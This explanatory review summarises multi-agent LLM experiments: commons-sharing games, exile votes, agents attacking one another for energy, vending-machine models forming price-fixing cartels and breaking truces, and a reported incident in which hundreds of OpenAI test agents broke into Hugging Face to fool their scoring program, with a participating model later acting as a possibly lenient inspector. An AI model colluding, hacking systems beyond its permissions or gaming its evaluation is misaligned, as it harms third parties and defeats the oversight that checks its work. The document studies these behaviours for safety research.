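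The agents could keep fishing forever if each caught 10 tons a month. If each caught 12, the stock would fall to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the lake would be empty in the third.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river, with five runs of each per model. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus managed this in 7 runs, and most models never did. The models seem to have failed mainly because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. They did better when the prompt told them to consider what would happen if everyone took too much. But this prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also stated the largest sustainable catch, so the models didn't have to do all the arithmetic themselves.

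In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined them, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The resource lasted in only a third of these runs. In one run where it lasted, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. This is a small example of agents restraining one another, but all five agents in each GovSim run used the same model.

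### Voting on who must leave

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents make laws. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish a round, and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings couldn't cover this. An agent could propose a law as a short computer program. The others saw a preview of its effects and voted on it, and the law took effect if it passed. Rehm tested eight recent models, though not the strongest available, and ran each one five times in each condition.

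When fish were plentiful, no agent starved in any of the 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with laws. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually sustain a catch of only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. At least one agent starved in every run of that version without laws, and in all but 2.5% of runs with laws.

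A group could have saved four of its members by exiling the fifth early enough. Agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Across all versions of the game, about 370 of 2,171 proposals would have exiled an agent named in the preview, and only about six of those passed.

The agents were much less reluctant to pass a removal law when they couldn't see who would suffer. Rehm tested one such law, varying only its timing and what voters saw. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. A gap remained even when voters were shown the full code. If this result holds more widely, it would be bad for humans in a world like Critch's, where most of the harm is delayed and no victim is named.

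Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised its success rate in the harshest version to 27.5%, and in 10 of the 11 successful runs all five agents stayed. Letting the agents reason for longer also raised the rate to 27.5%, but every one of those successes involved removing an agent, so the extra reasoning did not protect whoever was in the weakest position.

These preferences were also easy to change. Depending on which single sentence was added to the prompt, between 2.5% and 91% of agents voted for their own removal. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave under untested instructions.

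### Paying too little or too much

Groups can also fail when they try to cooperate. In a collective-risk dilemma, group members can pay into a fund to prevent a catastrophe. If the fund falls short of its target, the catastrophe happens with probability $p$ and members lose whatever they have kept.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports how five recent models played this game. Its figures imply that prevention costs half of the group's money, so the largest share the group can expect to keep is

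$$\max\left(1-p,\ \tfrac12\right)$$

It should pay nothing if $p$ is below 0.5, and half its money if $p$ is above 0.5. The table gives the percentage of this best possible result that each model lost.

| Model | No risk ($p=0$) | Even odds ($p=0.5$) | Certain catastrophe ($p=1$) | Average over all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
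| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45 | 47 | 100 | 57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 94 | 68 | 99.5 | 80 |

Gemini's agents nearly always paid an exactly equal share, even when there was no loss to prevent. Qwen's results fit groups that paid in about 45% of their money every time, just short of the half they needed, and so bore most of the cost of cooperation without any benefit. When there was no risk, Grok's groups must have given away nearly all their money, since they had no other way to lose it.

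All of this looks more like miscoordination than greed, and better models may not overcome it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that models that reason better are not always more cooperative, and that even strong models sometimes fail to coordinate when they would lose nothing by doing so.

### Attacks under scarcity

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents the option of killing one another. Their simulation is based on Sugarscape, a well-known 1990s model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. The language-model agents spent energy to move or stay alive, and died when they ran out. They could share energy, reproduce, or attack another agent and take what it had. Masumori and Ikegami described these options in the prompt but did not tell the agents to survive.

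In populations of up to 60 agents, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked others, and GPT-4o also shared a lot. In a much smaller test, two adjacent agents had 20 units of energy each and could get no more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. One agent told its victim, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy."

The Claude and GPT-4.1 models never attacked in this test, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but this doesn't fit very well with the peaceful behavior of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They don't say how many trials they ran, but all their percentages are multiples of one sixth, so 83.3% may mean five trials out of six.

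When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 16.7%. They take this as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct rather than game-playing. It could equally mean that GPT-4o was continuing whatever kind of story the prompt suggested. The distinction may not matter much for safety, because an agent that attacks for the sake of a story still does damage. But we can infer little from the attack rate about how the same model would behave under another prompt. All the models in the study are also now old.

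### Price-fixing among vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, created by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, is closer to ordinary business. Each model starts with $500, runs a vending machine in the same place as its rivals for a simulated year, and is scored only on its final bank balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the models can email, trade with and pay one another. They know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model is which.

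Models have repeatedly tried to fix prices. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models, and no longer used their deceptive tactics. Opus 4.8 also performed worse, as Hendrycks would predict from his example of the agent told not to get caught, though one model's poor results could have many causes.

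The improvement in behaviour didn't last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in six runs of a simulated vending competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but later moved towards fixing prices. Opus 5 broke 11 truces,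 GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

Kimi K3, which broke the fewest promises, finished last with about $3,200. But betrayal doesn't explain who won, since GPT-5.6 Sol made about $7,400 and Opus 5 about $7,000. (Vending Times gives Opus 5 $11,182, which was its average when it ran a machine on its own.)

The models came from three companies, so having different developers did not prevent collusion. It may have made collusion less stable, since the models broke 14 truces in six runs. However, a simulated year has a fixed end, and an agent has less reason to keep a promise when its dealings with others will soon be over. Real businesses seldom know when they will close, so their cartels might last longer.

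The customers, who were also simulated, had the most to lose from price-fixing. Opus 5 refunded them a total of $8.54 over the six runs. Nobody enforced the law on their behalf, and a model's score did not depend on treating them well. The results are therefore better evidence about unregulated competition than about markets with the bonds and inspectors that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Six runs are also too few to estimate how often any model would behave like this.

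### Towns of agents

Researchers have also let agents interact without giving them a single problem to solve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known early example, a simulated town from 2023 with 25 agents. After a user gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, the agents passed on invitations, and several turned up at the right time.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran a harsher version for 15 days of real time. Agents had to maintain their resources or lose some of their abilities. They could propose rules at the town hall, and a proposal that won 70% of the votes could redistribute resources, punish an agent or delete one. The researchers ran five separate worlds with the same roles and starting conditions. Four used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them.

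The outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population, and the worlds had visibly diverged within the first week. But with only one world for each condition, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the models rather than luck. The agents also had access to real news and weather, which could have made even otherwise identical worlds diverge.

Agents in the mixed world behaved differently from agents using the same model in a world where every agent used it. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the other agents around it. If so, a developer can't establish that an agent is safe by testing it alone or among copies of itself. Mixing models could make behaviour better or worse, and researchers would need to run many more worlds to find out which is more likely.

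### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence in this section on how a large group of agents behaves outside a simulation. For the investigation, staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research.

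OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another, and began leaving messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used their main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 agents joined the attack.

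They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI would score them, so they could fool the scoring program. They already had a way to produce answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed that a further check would disqualify them.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One directed hundreds of others, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing an action, but these sometimes failed and led to conflict.

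Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and others pressured them to do so. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run for the sake of an experiment, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents thought they would fail anyway, so they may have felt they were giving up little. Even so, the incident is some evidence against the hope that self-interest will keep AIs from conspiring, because the agents cooperated for days without a contract or any way to share a reward.

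### Those that stayed out

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but they did not necessarily object to it. Some may have finished before it began or arrived after it ended. A better guide is the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. Over 90% of them joined. At most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

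At least one agent worked out what another agent was probably doing to Hugging Face, judged it malicious, and refused to take part. Most of the others also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program, 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help or empower the group.

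Refusing to join did little to protect Hugging Face while hundreds of other agents continued the attack. An agent would have had to warn a human or obstruct the attack, and agents working in isolation may not have had a good way to warn anyone. The incident shows that recognising wrongdoing was not enough to stop most of these agents from taking part. It is less clear what they would have done if they had had an easy way to report it.

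The agents' choices were also far from independent. After an early success, participation among agents on the board soon rose from about 20% to over 90%. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of their eagerness. The attackers varied so little that the incident is a poor test of Brin's idea that rival AIs would hold one another to account. It is much better evidence for the danger of correlated failure, since one model's disposition appeared in hundreds of agents at once.

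### Copies and strangers as inspectors

METR's own methods provide some evidence about AIs checking other AIs. There were more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts, too many for its staff to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was examining.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description. The first inspector's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second inspector to review the same behaviour, that inspector said the first might have overstated how serious it was. METR found no specific evidence that either inspector was lying, but couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it elsewhere.

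An inspector from another company might have been more critical, but evidence from populations that mix different companies' models is limited. In Vending-Bench Arena, models from different companies undercut one another's cartels. This probably helped customers when it lowered prices, but the models did it to make money and were just as ready to propose the next cartel. In Emergence World, agents behaved differently when other models were present, but this doesn't show that one model would catch another's misconduct.

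The argument that rivalry between AI systems would protect humans currently rests much more on theory than on how agents have been observed to behave. A direct test would have models from several companies monitor one another, reward them for accurate reports, and then give some of them a reason to conspire. Emergence World already has much of what this test would need, since agents can file complaints at a police station and vote to punish offenders, and researchers can introduce an agent that deceives or manipulates the rest. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with copies of one model to see whether using different models helps.

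### Descendants and physical resources

The experiments provide evidence on whether AIs cooperate under scarcity, collude, or check one another. They can't settle the arguments about evolution, because hardly any of the agents had descendants. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, agents reproduced without being told to, and a population of GPT-4o mini agents grew exponentially. But parents and offspring all used the same model with the same standing instructions and remembered only their last three steps, so offspring could inherit almost nothing that would make one lineage more successful than another.

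*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulation that comes closer to testing Hendrycks's argument. Its agents need resources to reproduce and can leave artefacts for others to use. To test the argument, such a simulation would have to run for many generations and let offspring inherit differences in behaviour that affect how many copies of themselves they leave.

Something a little like inheritance did occur on OpenAI's message board. The agent that founded it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. Some agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted the practice. So useful habits could outlast the agents that invented them, even though no agent had copied itself. But all this happened within days, and METR's investigation does not show that these habits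 made any kind of agent more numerous.

The simulations are even less informative about competition for physical resources. The fish and energy were numbers in a program, so no person lost food or electricity when an agent took too much. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used other people's computers without permission, but they did so to get a better test score, and they still depended on OpenAI to keep them running. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. The attack faded soon afterwards.
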